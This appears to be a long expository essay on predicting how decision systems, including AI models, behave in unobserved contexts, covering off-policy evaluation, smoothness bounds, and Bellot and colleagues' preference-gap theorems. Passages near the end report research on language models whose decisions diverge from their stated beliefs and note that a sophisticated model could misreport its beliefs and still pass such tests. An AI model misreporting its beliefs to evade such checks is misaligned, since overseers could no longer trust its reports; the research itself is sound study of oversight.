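If the clinic's referrals depended only on age, children would have the same 15% referral rate at weekends as on weekdays. But the adult rate is 10% on weekdays and 5% at weekends, which contradicts this assumption. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference, which is about 2.9 times its standard error.

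The assumption could still hold if there is another cause that the record leaves out. Suppose the system also reads how ill each patient is, and fewer seriously ill adults come at weekends. The day would then affect who comes to the clinic without affecting how the system treats them. Suppose further that 4 of the 20 weekday children were seriously ill and the system referred 2 of them, along with 1 of the 16 who were mildly ill. The referral rate for weekend children would be

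(share seriously ill) · 50% + (share mildly ill) · 6.25%.

This gives about 24% if 40% of weekend children are seriously ill, and about 11% if only 10% are. The clinic could estimate the share who are seriously ill from another hospital's weekend records, even if that hospital uses different software, because the calculation needs information only about the patients.

We can use data on adults to test whether the day affects the system's decisions directly. If the system referred 50% of seriously ill adults on weekdays but only 20% at weekends, either the day would have a direct effect or the record would be missing another cause of its decisions. If the two rates matched, the system could still treat seriously ill children differently at weekends, and we couldn't detect this from decisions about the observed groups.

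If the system is software, an engineer can sometimes check this part of the assumption directly by confirming that the program has no access to the date or to anything that reveals it. The day then can't affect the program's decision once the other inputs are fixed, and the clinic doesn't have to infer this from the record.

### What 20 children can support

All these predictions depend on the rate for weekday children, which comes from only 20 patients and has a 95% confidence interval of 3.2% to 37.9%. The last column of the table shows how much the predictions could change if that rate could be anywhere in this interval and the adults' rates were exact.

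| Assumption | Weekend children, if the observed rates are exact | Allowing for the small sample of children |
|---|---|---|
| One attribute changes the rate by at most 10 points | 5% to 15% | 0% to 15% |
| Effects add in probability | 10% | 0% to 33% |
| Effects add in log-odds | 7.7% | 1.5% to 22% |
| Rates come from a common distribution | average of 10% | average of 6% to 18% |
| The day matters only through illness, and 40% of weekend children are seriously ill | 24% | 3% to 55% |

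The range in the last row is very wide because it uses separate 95% intervals for seriously and mildly ill children. It includes all the other predictions in the middle column, so the clinic can't tell from this sample which assumption is best.

The smoothness range widens least because its upper end comes from the 280 weekend adults. Allowing for sampling error in their rate would raise that end to about 18%. The assumption also limits the rate for weekday children to 20%, since they differ from weekday adults only in age. The sample of 20 weekday children is too small to test this, because their true rate could be nearly 28 points above that of weekday adults.

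### Which resemblances count

A child seen on a weekend belongs to several groups with different referral rates. The rate is 15% among children, 5% among weekend patients, and 8.7% among all patients. Philosophers call the question of which group to use the *reference class problem*.

In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argued that the reference class problem affects versions of all the main interpretations of probability, though people often treat it as a difficulty only for those who define probability as a frequency. He proposed treating conditional probability, such as π(refer | weekend child), as the basic idea. The probability of a referral can then differ for each description of the patient, so there is no need to ask for the one true probability. But Hájek conceded that this leaves the practical problem of deciding which conditional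 probability to rely on. The clinic has this problem too, because it knows which probability it wants but has no direct evidence about that probability.

Choosing the most specific group with enough data wouldn't determine which group to use either, because "children" and "weekend patients" are equally specific and neither contains the other.

Nelson Goodman's *new riddle of induction*, which he set out in the 1950s, shows that even the choice of attributes involves an assumption. Goodman defined an object as "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same evidence therefore seems to support both the prediction that emeralds first examined after that date will be green and the prediction that they will be blue.

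A similar trick works on the triage table. Instead of describing visits by age and day, we can describe them by age and whether they are "crossed", meaning that the patient is a weekend adult or a weekday child. Weekday adults and weekend children are then both uncrossed. Among adults, the rate is 10% for uncrossed visits and 5% for crossed ones, so crossing lowers it by 5 points. If effects add in probability, the rate for weekend children should be 5 points above the 15% for weekday children, or 20%. This is twice the earlier prediction, although the data and the assumption of additivity are the same.

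"Crossed" seems artificial because we defined it in terms of age and day, but someone who started with age and crossing could define a weekend as a crossed visit by an adult or an uncrossed visit by a child. The definitions alone therefore don't favour either description. Goodman's answer was that we should prefer *entrenched* terms, meaning those that people have used successfully in past predictions. Age and day meet this standard for predicting what people do. Whether they meet it for predicting what a machine-learning system does is less clear, because the system may group its inputs in ways that no person has a word for.

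### Actions that an old rule never took

Companies face the same problem when they want to replace one decision rule with another. *Off-policy evaluation* uses a record of what happened under the old rule to estimate how well a new one would perform. The unknown is usually the average outcome of an action, such as the recovery rate after a prescription, rather than the probability of a decision. The record contains no outcomes for actions the old rule never took, as with prescriptions for weekend adults.

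The standard method, *inverse propensity weighting*, gives more weight to actions that the new rule would take more often than the old rule did. If the old rule refers 5% of weekend adults and the new one would refer 10%, the outcome of each referral counts twice. If the new rule would also prescribe to 20% of weekend adults, but the record contains no such prescriptions, the method leaves out this 20%, which is the same as scoring each of those prescriptions zero.

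The effect of this zero depends on how the company scores outcomes. The method treats untried prescriptions as failures if recovery scores 1 and anything else scores 0, but as successes if recovery scores 0 and anything else scores −1. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, show how badly this can mislead a program that searches for the best rule. In their example, rewards range from −1 to 0, with an average of −0.1 for a good rule and −0.7 for a bad one. If the bad rule takes untried actions 60% of the time and each has a reward of −1, leaving them out raises its estimated reward by 0.6, to −0.1. The two rules then look equally good, however much data there is.

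Averaging the weights can reveal the problem. In a large record, they average 1 if the old rule sometimes took each action that the new rule would take. In the clinic example, they would average 0.8 among weekend adults, because the new rule would take an untried action 20% of the time. The shortfall measures how often the new rule would take untried actions, but not how good those actions are.

Sachdeva and colleagues compared several ways to handle actions that the old rule never took. A company can forbid these actions, limit how often a new rule may take them, or guess their missing rewards, either by assuming the worst or by fitting a regression model. The researchers tested these approaches on CIFAR10, a set of labelled images, and on credit-card fraud data. To create gaps in the data, they set an action's probability under the old rule to zero whenever it fell below 1%.

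Limiting the use of untried actions worked well on both datasets. On the images, accuracy fell only from 88.4% to 84.7% as the share of untried actions rose from 43% to 81%. (Sachdeva and colleagues' table labels these figures as error rates, but they must be accuracies, because the best possible settings have the highest values.) Forbidding untried actions altogether worked poorly, perhaps because it often excluded the best action. Methods that used a regression model did well when the model was good, but became much less accurate when the researchers removed some of its input features.

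The most successful remedy is to choose a rule that stays close to actions with known results. A company designing a new triage system can do this. A clinic that wants to predict how an existing system will treat children who come in on weekends can't choose the rule, so it has to fill the gap with an assumption or collect more data.

### Bounds from smoothness

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, use smoothness to put bounds on the missing outcomes. Let μ(x) be the average outcome of an action in context x, and let d(x, x′) be the distance between two contexts. They assume that

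|μ(x) − μ(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

for every pair of contexts. Mathematicians call this a *Lipschitz condition*. Each context with data then gives a lower limit of μ(x′) − L · d(x, x′) for an unobserved context x, and the highest of these limits is the one that counts. The upper limit works the same way in reverse. The range for weekend children followed this method, with L equal to 10 points and distance equal to the number of attributes that differ. Khan and colleagues proved that nobody could obtain narrower bounds from the same assumption, even with unlimited data from the observed contexts. As L increases, the bounds widen until they match Manski's worst-case bounds.

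The data can show that L is too small. Khan and colleagues demonstrated this with 1,299 observations of yeast, each with eight measurements and one of four labels. They simulated an old rule that never took actions with a probability below 5% and evaluated a new one that sometimes did. They repeatedly drew samples of different sizes and checked whether the outcomes estimated from each sample changed too quickly for a given L.

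| L | 1,000 observations | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 10.6% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The figures show how often the estimates were consistent with each value of L. An analyst would almost always have found L = 2 acceptable with 5,000 observations, but would usually have ruled it out with 10,000. L = 3 is only the smallest whole number that this test did not rule out. Khan and colleagues point out that outcomes may change much faster where there are no data, so choosing L for that region requires a judgement about the particular problem.

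They also applied the method to one hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009, when the site showed featured articles at random. By discarding some of the 16,628 visits, they imitated an old rule that showed only promising articles to users who seemed unlikely to click. They then evaluated rules that would show other articles to some of these users. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of the data points had no overlap with the old rule. With L = 1, the method's ranges were 74% to 92% narrower than Manski's. A regression model that extrapolated from the old rule's data overestimated the click rate.

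Khan and colleagues suggest asking how smooth the outcomes would have to be to support a particular decision, rather than settling on one value of L. One of the Yahoo rules would have a click rate of at least 4.5% if L were at most 0.5. Similarly, if the clinic can handle a referral rate of up to 20% among weekend children, it needs to assume only that changing one attribute moves the rate by at most 15 points. A manager may find this easier to judge than whether the limit is exactly 10.

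The method works less well when each context has many attributes. The best possible mean squared error shrinks roughly like n^(−2/(k + 2)), where n is the number of observations and k is the number of attributes. Halving this error takes four times as much data with two attributes, but 32 times as much with eight. Contexts with many attributes also tend to be far apart, which makes the bounds loose. The analyst also has to choose how to measure distance, and this choice is another form of the reference class problem.

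### Matching papers with reviewers

Smoothness was more useful in a study of how academic conferences choose reviewers. Organisers often use an algorithm that matches papers with reviewers based on the reviewers' stated preferences and past work. Some conferences add randomness to the matching to stop dishonest reviewers from arranging to review their friends' papers. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) used this randomness to estimate how well other algorithms would have done.

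One study examined a workshop with 95 papers and 35 reviewers, and the 2022 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, with 8,450 papers and 3,145 reviewers. The main measure of quality was how much expertise reviewers said they had on the papers they received. Many of the alternative assignment algorithms would have paired papers with reviewers who had no chance of receiving them under the original algorithm.

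One assumption Saveski and colleagues made was *monotonicity*, which means that if one reviewer-paper pair scores at least as high as another on every measure of similarity, the reviewer's expertise should be at least as high too. Among comparable observed pairs, this held for 80% at the workshop and 76% at AAAI. Expertise ratings are noisy, so some exceptions would occur even if the assumption held on average. Saveski and colleagues changed the observed ratings as little as possible to make them fit the assumption.

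For smoothness, L was set to values that fewer than 10%, 5% or 1% of the observed comparisons violated. At AAAI, the strictest value let expertise change by one point, on a scale from 0 to 5, when one similarity score changed by 0.1. This is a weak restriction, but it narrowed the ranges considerably because most unobserved pairs closely resembled an observed one. The median distance from an unobserved pair to the nearest observed pair at AAAI was 0.0011, on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible distance. Even with the loosest value of L, expertise could differ by only about 0.1 points over that distance. Weekend children are much further from the clinic's other groups, because they differ from every other group in at least one whole attribute.

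At the workshop, giving more weight to a reviewer's past work improved expertise, and a moderate increase did so even under the worst-case bounds. A very large increase produced so many new pairs that the ranges became wide and the regression models gave conflicting estimates. At AAAI, the worst-case bounds were too wide to be informative, but all the other methods indicated that giving past work little weight led to worse matches. The randomness itself seemed to reduce expertise very little at either event.

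Saveski and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of L assumes the unobserved pairs are as smooth as the observed ones. This might not be true, because the algorithm avoided many of the unobserved pairs that looked like worse matches. The small distances make the assumption more believable but do not show that it is true.

### Predicting people's choices in new settings

A theory of how decisions work can also connect one context with another. Economists have long used such theories to predict people's choices, and they can compare them with flexible machine-learning methods that assume much less. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison using experiments on gambling. In these experiments, people state their *certainty equivalent* for a gamble, the guaranteed amount of money they consider just as good as taking it. The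 data covered 44 groups of participants from 14 papers.

The economic models were expected utility, in which people weigh the value of each prize by its probability, and cumulative prospect theory, which also allows people to distort the probabilities. The flexible methods were a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which predicts from similar gambles in the training data.

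When Andrews and colleagues fitted and tested the methods on the same group, both flexible methods beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, though prospect theory's error was on average only 6% larger than the random forest's. They then fitted each method to one group and used it to predict another. Because some groups are harder to predict, they divided each error by the lowest error any of the methods achieved when fitted to the target group itself. The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest often did as well as prospect theory, but its worst failures were much larger.

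These ranges contain the error for a new group with at least 81% probability if the new group comes from the same distribution as the other 44. This is the exchangeability assumption behind partial pooling, but here it applies to whole groups of people, and the distribution can have any shape.

The random forest and other flexible methods seem to have trouble predicting choices for new gambles rather than for new people. Andrews and colleagues tested whether these methods fail because they learn quirks of the people they are trained on. They used data from 30 groups from different countries, nearly all of whom had considered the same 27 gambles. In this test, the ranges of transfer errors for the economic and flexible methods were indistinguishable.

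A simplified example from the paper shows why. Suppose people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A new gamble pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. A decision tree fitted only to the first gamble predicts $3 again. An expected-utility model fitted to the same gamble predicts nearly $11, because it includes a formula for how the value of a gamble depends on its prizes and probabilities. Nobody would accept $3 in place of the new gamble, which always pays at least $10, but the decision tree has no rule that excludes this prediction.

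Children triaged on weekends are like a new gamble, so this study supports using a structured model for them if the structure is right. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to describe choices between gambles, which gave it an advantage that a new theory of triage software would lack. The gap between the methods also narrowed when Andrews and colleagues trained them on three groups instead of one.

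### The dispute over Centaur

A much larger flexible model might learn the necessary structure from data. In *Centaur* (2024), Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced a language model that predicts how people behave in psychology experiments. Centaur is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with further training on a dataset called Psych-101, as heise online's *Study* explains. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in 2025, reports that this dataset contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments.

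The *Nature* paper claims that Centaur predicts the choices of new participants better than existing cognitive models do, and that it also succeeds with experiments that have a new background story, a modified structure or an entirely new subject. Predicting new participants in a familiar experiment is like predicting new people's valuations of familiar gambles, a task on which flexible methods did as well as economic models in the study by Andrews and colleagues. Success with a new subject is stronger evidence of extrapolation, because the model has to connect contexts that differ in more than their wording.

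Part of the dispute about Centaur is whether a model that predicts behaviour also explains it. *Not Even Wrong: On the Limits of Prediction as Explanation in Cognitive Science* (2025) addresses this question. Someone who only wants a forecast may not need an explanation, but without one it is harder to tell which new situations the model can handle.

In *Predicting human behaviour*, the psychologist Tom Stafford reports on a 2026 talk by Dokyun Lee about using language models in place of human participants. Lee argued that these models can reproduce patterns in their training data, and fill in cases between them, without learning what causes the behaviour. The same physical laws let us predict the paths of both a kicked ball and a rocket, but a model without such laws has no comparable basis for predicting a new situation. Lee also pointed out that rewording a question without changing its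 meaning can reverse a language model's answer.

According to Stafford, Lee's main difficulty with checking these models is that there are no data for a truly new situation. This is true of any one situation, but researchers can withhold whole experiments from training and test how well the model predicts them, as the tests of Centaur on new subjects did. Success would be evidence that the model also predicts other experiments that differ from the training data to a similar degree. That evidence would be weaker if the language model's earlier training text had described the withheld experiments, which is possible because Llama was trained on a vast amount of text before Psych-101. Researchers could avoid this problem by designing a new experiment and recording the model's predictions before anyone takes part.

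## Bounds that assume the system pursues a goal

In the gambling experiments, the economic models predicted choices in new gambles better because they included a theory of how people choose. A simple theory for software is that a system has a goal and makes the decision it expects to serve that goal best. An observer who accepts this theory can predict a decision in a new situation by working out what the system would expect each option to achieve there. Bellot and colleagues asked how much such an observer can predict from past behaviour. They assume exact probabilities throughout, so their results are infinite-sample guarantees.

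### Causal models and grounding

They describe both the real environment and the system's world model as *structural causal models*. Such a model has variables we can observe, such as treatment, blood pressure and recovery, and hidden factors, such as a patient's general fitness. Each observed variable has a function that determines its value from other variables and the hidden factors. The hidden factors have a probability distribution, and their values together determine the values of all the observed variables. The functions can't form a loop, so the model can't describe a patient whose blood pressure affects an illness that in turn affects blood pressure.

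The model is causal because it also covers *interventions*. To represent a drug that gives everyone high blood pressure, we replace the function for blood pressure with the constant "high" and leave the other functions unchanged. This is different from selecting patients who already have high blood pressure. Those patients may be less fit, which could also slow their recovery, whereas the drug raises the blood pressure of fit people too.

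A system's world model may be wrong about the real environment, so an observer needs an assumption that connects the two. *Grounding* is the assumption that the system's beliefs about the effects of its decisions match the effects observed in its training environment. This is plausible if the system learned by trial and error there. Bellot and colleagues also assume that the system maximises expected utility according to its world model, and that the observer can see each case's utility, which is a number from 0 to 1.

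With these assumptions, an observer can predict what the system prefers under training conditions by comparing the average utility of each option. These predictions may fail when conditions change.

### Two world models that fit the same data

Suppose a medical system chooses between treatments A and B. In its training environment, 40% of patients had high blood pressure. The utility is 1 if a patient recovers and 0 otherwise. A hospital wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that gives all of them high blood pressure.

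The example has five equally common types of patient, but nobody can tell which type a patient is. The last two columns of the table show what two world models predict if every patient has high blood pressure.

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Treatments that work under usual conditions | With high blood pressure, model 1 | With high blood pressure, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | B | B | B |
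| 2 | Normal | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Normal | A | B | A |
| 4 | High | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Normal | Neither | B | A |
| **Recovery with A** | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| **Recovery with B** | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit the training data perfectly and agree about types 1 and 4, who have high blood pressure anyway. They disagree about the other 60% of patients, because nobody has seen how those patients respond to treatment when their blood pressure is high. A system with model 1 would choose B for the hospital's patients, and a system with model 2 would choose A. More data from the training environment wouldn't show which model the system has.

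### When the data rule out a decision

The *preference gap* between two decisions is the difference in their expected utility under the system's world model. When blood pressure is high, the gap for B over A is +0.6 in model 1 and −0.4 in model 2. Bellot and colleagues look for the lowest preference gap among all the world models that fit the data. If even the lowest is above zero, the system prefers B whichever of these models it has, so it won't choose A.

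They call a system *weakly predictable* in a context if the data rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the data rule out all but one. With only two options, these are the same. The triage system has three. If the data showed that it won't prescribe, it would be weakly predictable, but we still wouldn't know whether it would refer the patient or send them home. Weak predictability is enough for safety if the data rule out every dangerous option.

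Their Theorem 1 covers changes that set some variables to known values z. In context c, the preference gap for decision d over an alternative d* is at least L(d) − U(d*), where

L(d) = m(d) · v(d) / (m(d) + r(d)),

U(d*) = (m(d*) · v(d*) + r(d*)) / (m(d*) + r(d*)).

Suppose every training case received decision d. Then m(d) is the share of cases with both the values z and the context c, v(d) is the average utility of those cases, and r(d) is the share of cases without the values z.

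Nobody has observed how the cases without the values z respond to the change. L(d) is calculated under the worst assumption about them, that they would all end up in context c with a utility of 0. U(d*) is calculated under the best assumption for the alternative, that they would all end up in context c with a utility of 1. This applies Manski's worst-case reasoning once to each option.

In the medical example, the only context is blood pressure, so both denominators are 1. With B, 40% of patients had high blood pressure and recovered, so L(B) = 0.4. With A, 20% had high blood pressure and recovered, and another 60% had normal blood pressure, so U(A) = 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The lower bound for B over A is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, which equals the gap in model 2. The lower bound for A over B is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both bounds are negative, so the data rule out neither treatment.

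Theorem 1 rules out every decision that the data can rule out without further assumptions. For any remaining decision, Bellot and colleagues can construct a world model that fits the data and makes that decision at least as good as any other.

The formula becomes simpler if m and r are the same for both decisions. The data then rule out d* if

(v(d) − v(d*)) · m > r.

With no further context, the required difference in recovery rates among patients with high blood pressure depends only on how common high blood pressure was in training.

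| Training patients with high blood pressure | Difference in recovery needed to rule out the worse treatment |
|---|---|
| 40% | No difference is enough |
| 60% | More than 67 points |
| 80% | More than 25 points |
| 90% | More than 11 points |
| 99% | More than 1 point |

In the example, the difference is 50 points, because B cured all the patients with high blood pressure and A cured half of them. If more than two thirds of the training patients had high blood pressure, this difference would rule out A.

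The condition is much harder to satisfy in rare contexts. Weekday children make up 2% of the clinic's patients, so m is at most 0.02. To rule out a decision for them, more than 98% of all patients must already have the values z. The requirement is so strict because Theorem 1 allows the change to move other patients into the context. If the observer knows this can't happen, as with a patient's age, they can do the calculation within the group and need only the share of that group that already has the values z.

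The formula includes the outcomes of decisions but not the decision probabilities π(d | c). The assumptions already imply that, in training, the system preferred the option with the best average outcome, so the observer learns nothing more from seeing which option it preferred.

### Several environments and less specific changes

Theorem 2 extends the result to systems grounded in several environments. Suppose a change gives every patient high blood pressure and a new diet, and only 30% of the original patients already had both. In an experiment that put everyone on the new diet, 90% had high blood pressure. The share of patients whose response to both conditions nobody has seen falls from 70% in the original data to 10% in the experiment. An observer can calculate L(d) from one environment and U(d*) from another, choosing the pair that gives the highest lower bound, so adding an experiment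 cannot weaken the bound.

However, the system must also be grounded in the experiment. If researchers ran the experiment without the system and never gave it the results, they would learn more about the treatments, but the system's beliefs might still be wrong.

Theorem 3 covers the case where a system knows that some variables will behave differently, but neither it nor the observer knows how. No data can then rule out any decision. For example, every patient's blood pressure might switch from high to normal or from normal to high. Nobody has seen any patient in their new condition, so a world model that fits the data could predict that every patient would recover with A and none with B, or the reverse. The preference gap can therefore be anything from −1 to +1.

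Theorem 4 covers an intermediate case, in which the system and the observer know how common each context will be after the change. Suppose the hospital wants to treat older patients, 90% of whom have high blood pressure. We can work out the bound by imagining 100 patients.

With B, the 40 who had high blood pressure in training all recovered. At most the other 60 would fail to recover with high blood pressure, so at least 30 of the 90 would recover after the change. With A, 20 of the original 40 recovered, and at most all of the other 60 would, so at most 80 of the 90 would recover. The preference gap for B over A is therefore at least (30 − 80)/90 ≈ −0.56. In general, the bound is

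(P_σ(c) − F − S − 2r) / P_σ(c),

where P_σ(c) is the share of cases in context c after the change. F is the share of all training cases that were in context c and failed with the preferred decision, and S is the share that were in context c and succeeded with the alternative. As before, r is the share whose response nobody has seen, here the 60% with normal blood pressure. (The last term of the formula in the paper's main text has the wrong sign. The version in its appendix matches the paper's own example, which gives −0.55.)

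For A over B, the formula allows for 100 recoveries with B among only 90 patients, so it gives −1, which is no restriction. Limiting the recoveries to 90 raises the bound to (10 − 90)/90 ≈ −0.89. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 4 doesn't always give the best possible bound, so a system may be predictable even when the theorem can't show it.

The theorem also assumes that only blood pressure has changed. If older patients respond differently to a treatment than younger ones with the same blood pressure, the bound may be wrong.

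### Relaxing the assumptions

Few real systems always choose the option with the highest expected utility. Bellot and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the system reliably avoids an option only if another is better by more than a margin, λ. To rule out an option, the lower bound on the preference gap must therefore exceed λ rather than zero. Suppose 90% of training patients had high blood pressure, and B cured all of them while A cured half. The lower bound for B over A would be 0.90 − (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.35, which would rule out A for any λ below 0.35.

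The observer has to supply a value for λ, and a fixed margin doesn't describe every kind of mistake. If a language model takes the worse option 1% of the time, however bad that option is, no λ makes the assumption true, so we can't use the theorem to estimate how often the model will choose A.

The assumption that the observer can see the system's utility is also doubtful. A developer may reward the system for improving a measurement in a blood test, but the system may end up pursuing something that usually accompanied a good result in training. Without an assumption about how the rewarded measurement relates to what the system pursues, the preference gap could again be anything from −1 to +1.

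Bellot and colleagues suggest assuming that when the test result is good, the system also counts the patient as healthy with probability at least α. The lower bound for B over A is then

α · P_B(high blood pressure, good result) − 1.

With α = 0.9, the bound is 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64. For A over B, it is 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82. The original bounds were −0.4 and −0.8.

This relaxation can never rule out a decision, because the formula can't exceed zero, even with α = 1. It limits how often the system counts a good result as a failure but not how often it counts a bad result as a success. We can fix this by also assuming that the system counts patients with bad results as healthy with probability at most β. The lower bound for B over A becomes

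α · P_B(high, good) + (1 − β) · P_A(high, bad) − 1.

With α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, this is −0.46 in the original example. If 90% of training patients had high blood pressure and B cured all of them while A cured half, it would be about +0.22, enough to rule out A.

These assumptions concern only how the test result and the system's goal were related in training. The calculation already assumes the worst case for patients whose response to the change nobody has seen, so the relationship doesn't need to hold for them.

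The original bounds also assume nothing about which variables affect which others. Knowing part of this structure can make the bounds much narrower. For example, the observer might know that, among smokers and non-smokers separately, patients with naturally high blood pressure respond to treatment just as other patients would if a drug raised their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues call this *partial unconfoundedness*.

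Suppose half of the patients with high blood pressure in training smoked, and that B cured all the patients, while A cured 70% of the non-smokers and 30% of the smokers. B would cure everyone who takes the second drug, whatever the mix of smokers and non-smokers. If the observer doesn't know how that drug affects smoking, the share of non-smokers could be from 20% to 80%, so A would cure between 38% and 62%. The lower bound on B's advantage over A rises from −0.4 to +0.38, and the data rule out A.

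The assumption excludes both world models in the earlier table, neither of which predicts that B would cure everyone. Both models fit the data perfectly, so the observer needs a reason beyond the data to believe the assumption. The system's world model must satisfy the assumption too. Bellot and colleagues suggest that someone could tell the system about the causal structure, but this would work only if the system changed its world model accordingly.

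They also relax grounding to allow small errors in the system's beliefs, which lowers the bounds further. Other limitations are harder to remove. For example, a developer may train a system never to take actions that fit some description of harm, regardless of their expected utility. The theorems don't apply to such a system, although its rule could make it easier to predict.

### When the goal is unknown

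The problem is harder when an observer has to infer the system's goal from its behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse and colleagues (2023) study which goals an observer can't tell apart, given various kinds of data. Some of these ambiguities are harmless. For instance, doubling every reward doesn't change the best decisions in any environment.

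Other ambiguities matter when the environment changes. Suppose specialists see half of all referred patients in time. One goal gives the triage system 1 point for every referral. Another gives it 2 points for every referral that leads to an appointment in time and nothing for the rest. A referral is worth 1 point on average under both goals, so the system would make the same decisions with either. If the specialists went on strike, a system with the first goal would keep referring patients, while a system with the second would have no reason to.

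Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows neither the system's goal nor how rational it is. Any behaviour then fits many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it. If the triage system sends home an adult with chest pain, it may aim to save specialists' time and do so well. Or it may aim to make patients healthy but underestimate the danger of chest pain. It could even aim to waste specialists' time and consistently choose the worst way to do so.

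Under the second explanation, but not the first, the system would start referring these patients if the supplier gave it accurate information about chest pain. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some clearly wrong combinations are about as simple as the right one. An observer therefore has to assume something about the system's goal or rationality that behaviour alone can't establish.

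### Testing whether choices fit a goal

Behaviour can sometimes show that an assumption of rationality is false. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean (2015) developed tests of rationality that apply when the observer can't see what information a person has. The tests use data on how often the person takes each action in each true state of the world.

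Suppose half of the clinic's patients need a specialist, and the triage system refers 80% of them and 30% of the others. Of the patients it sends home, 22% need a specialist. If failing to refer such a patient is four times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the system should refer anyone with more than a 20% chance of needing one, so it would do better on average by referring everyone it now sends home. This means the system isn't making optimal use of its information about each patient, whatever that information is.

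This conclusion depends on knowing how bad each mistake is. Of the patients the system refers, 73% need a specialist. If the goal were unknown, its decisions would therefore be consistent with any goal that makes a missed patient between 0.375 and 3.5 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. With two options and two states, some goal will always fit the system's decisions.

Caplin and Dean's other test compares several decision problems. Suppose the system works in two clinics where mistakes do different amounts of harm. If swapping the information it gathers between the two clinics would raise its total expected utility, no single cost function for gathering information could explain its behaviour in both.

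Language models can state their beliefs, which makes another kind of test possible. Bellot and colleagues suggest that an observer could ask a model what it would do in a new environment, but note that its answer may not match its actions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether models' stated probabilities could explain their decisions. They gave each model descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision.

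The tests don't require a known goal or perfect rationality. They cover systems that balance expected utility against a penalty, such as one for departing from a default policy. These systems can choose at random, with probabilities that depend on how good each option seems.

One test assumes that a model's stated probability of a disease should reflect all the relevant information the model has. Suppose the model assigns two groups of patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it only in the first group. If the disease turns out to be more common in the first group, the model's decisions contain information that its stated probability left out.

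The other test checks whether the model moves towards options that are relatively better for a patient with the disease as the stated probability of disease rises. Since the observer doesn't know the model's goal, the test looks for any set of values for the options that would make the model's choices consistent with this rule.

Yamin and colleagues proved that the observed decisions fit some system of this general kind that holds the stated beliefs if and only if the model passes both tests. But they acknowledge that passing doesn't prove the model holds those beliefs, because a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

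The tests covered GPT-5 (with minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all models from 2025, on four medical tasks. Two tasks used real data on heart disease and diabetes, and two used expert-built models of childhood fever and crying. Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. Yamin and colleagues measured how much information the stated probabilities left out by comparing predictions of the disease based on those probabilities alone with predictions that also used the model's decision.

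| Model | Average reduction in squared error from adding the decision |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% |

The reduction also varied widely between tasks. For Llama, it was about 30% on diabetes but only 5% on fever. The 95% interval was entirely above zero in 8 of the 16 combinations. A model can fail without hiding anything, since rounding or random variation in its stated probability could also leave out useful information.

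The models did better on the second test. In 9 combinations, the 95% interval indicated that decisions moved in the right direction. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the rule. The other 6 combinations were compatible with no change in the model's decisions between some levels of stated probability.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models' stated probabilities were consistent with each other. For example, a model's probability of disease for a patient of unknown age should equal the average of its probabilities for each age group, weighted by its probability that the patient is in that group. All the models typically made much larger errors on this test than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities. A model's decisions can therefore roughly match its stated probabilities even when those probabilities are inconsistent with each other.

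A system's stated beliefs can help predict a new decision, but they cannot replace knowing its world model. The tests cover only the kinds of cases the researchers tried, so a system could pass them and still act against its stated beliefs when conditions change.

### Recovering a world model by asking

An observer who can give the system goals has another way to learn about its world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices. The method infers the model from the agent's policy and goals, whereas researchers who infer goals from behaviour usually start with the policy and a model of the environment.

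Suppose a robot presses a button that opens a door with probability p, and we want to find out what value of p the robot has learned. We let it choose whether to aim for at most r openings in 100 presses or more than r, and its action shows which goal it chose. "More than r" is the safer choice when r is very low. As r rises, an optimal robot switches to "at most r" at the median number of openings. If it switches when r is about 30, the value it learned must be about 30%, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of presses.

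Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem requires only that the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, for goals with up to n steps. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

| Longest goals, in steps | Minimum success compared with the best possible | Maximum error if p = 30% | Maximum error if p = 0.1% |
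|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 90% | 6.8 points | 0.47 points |
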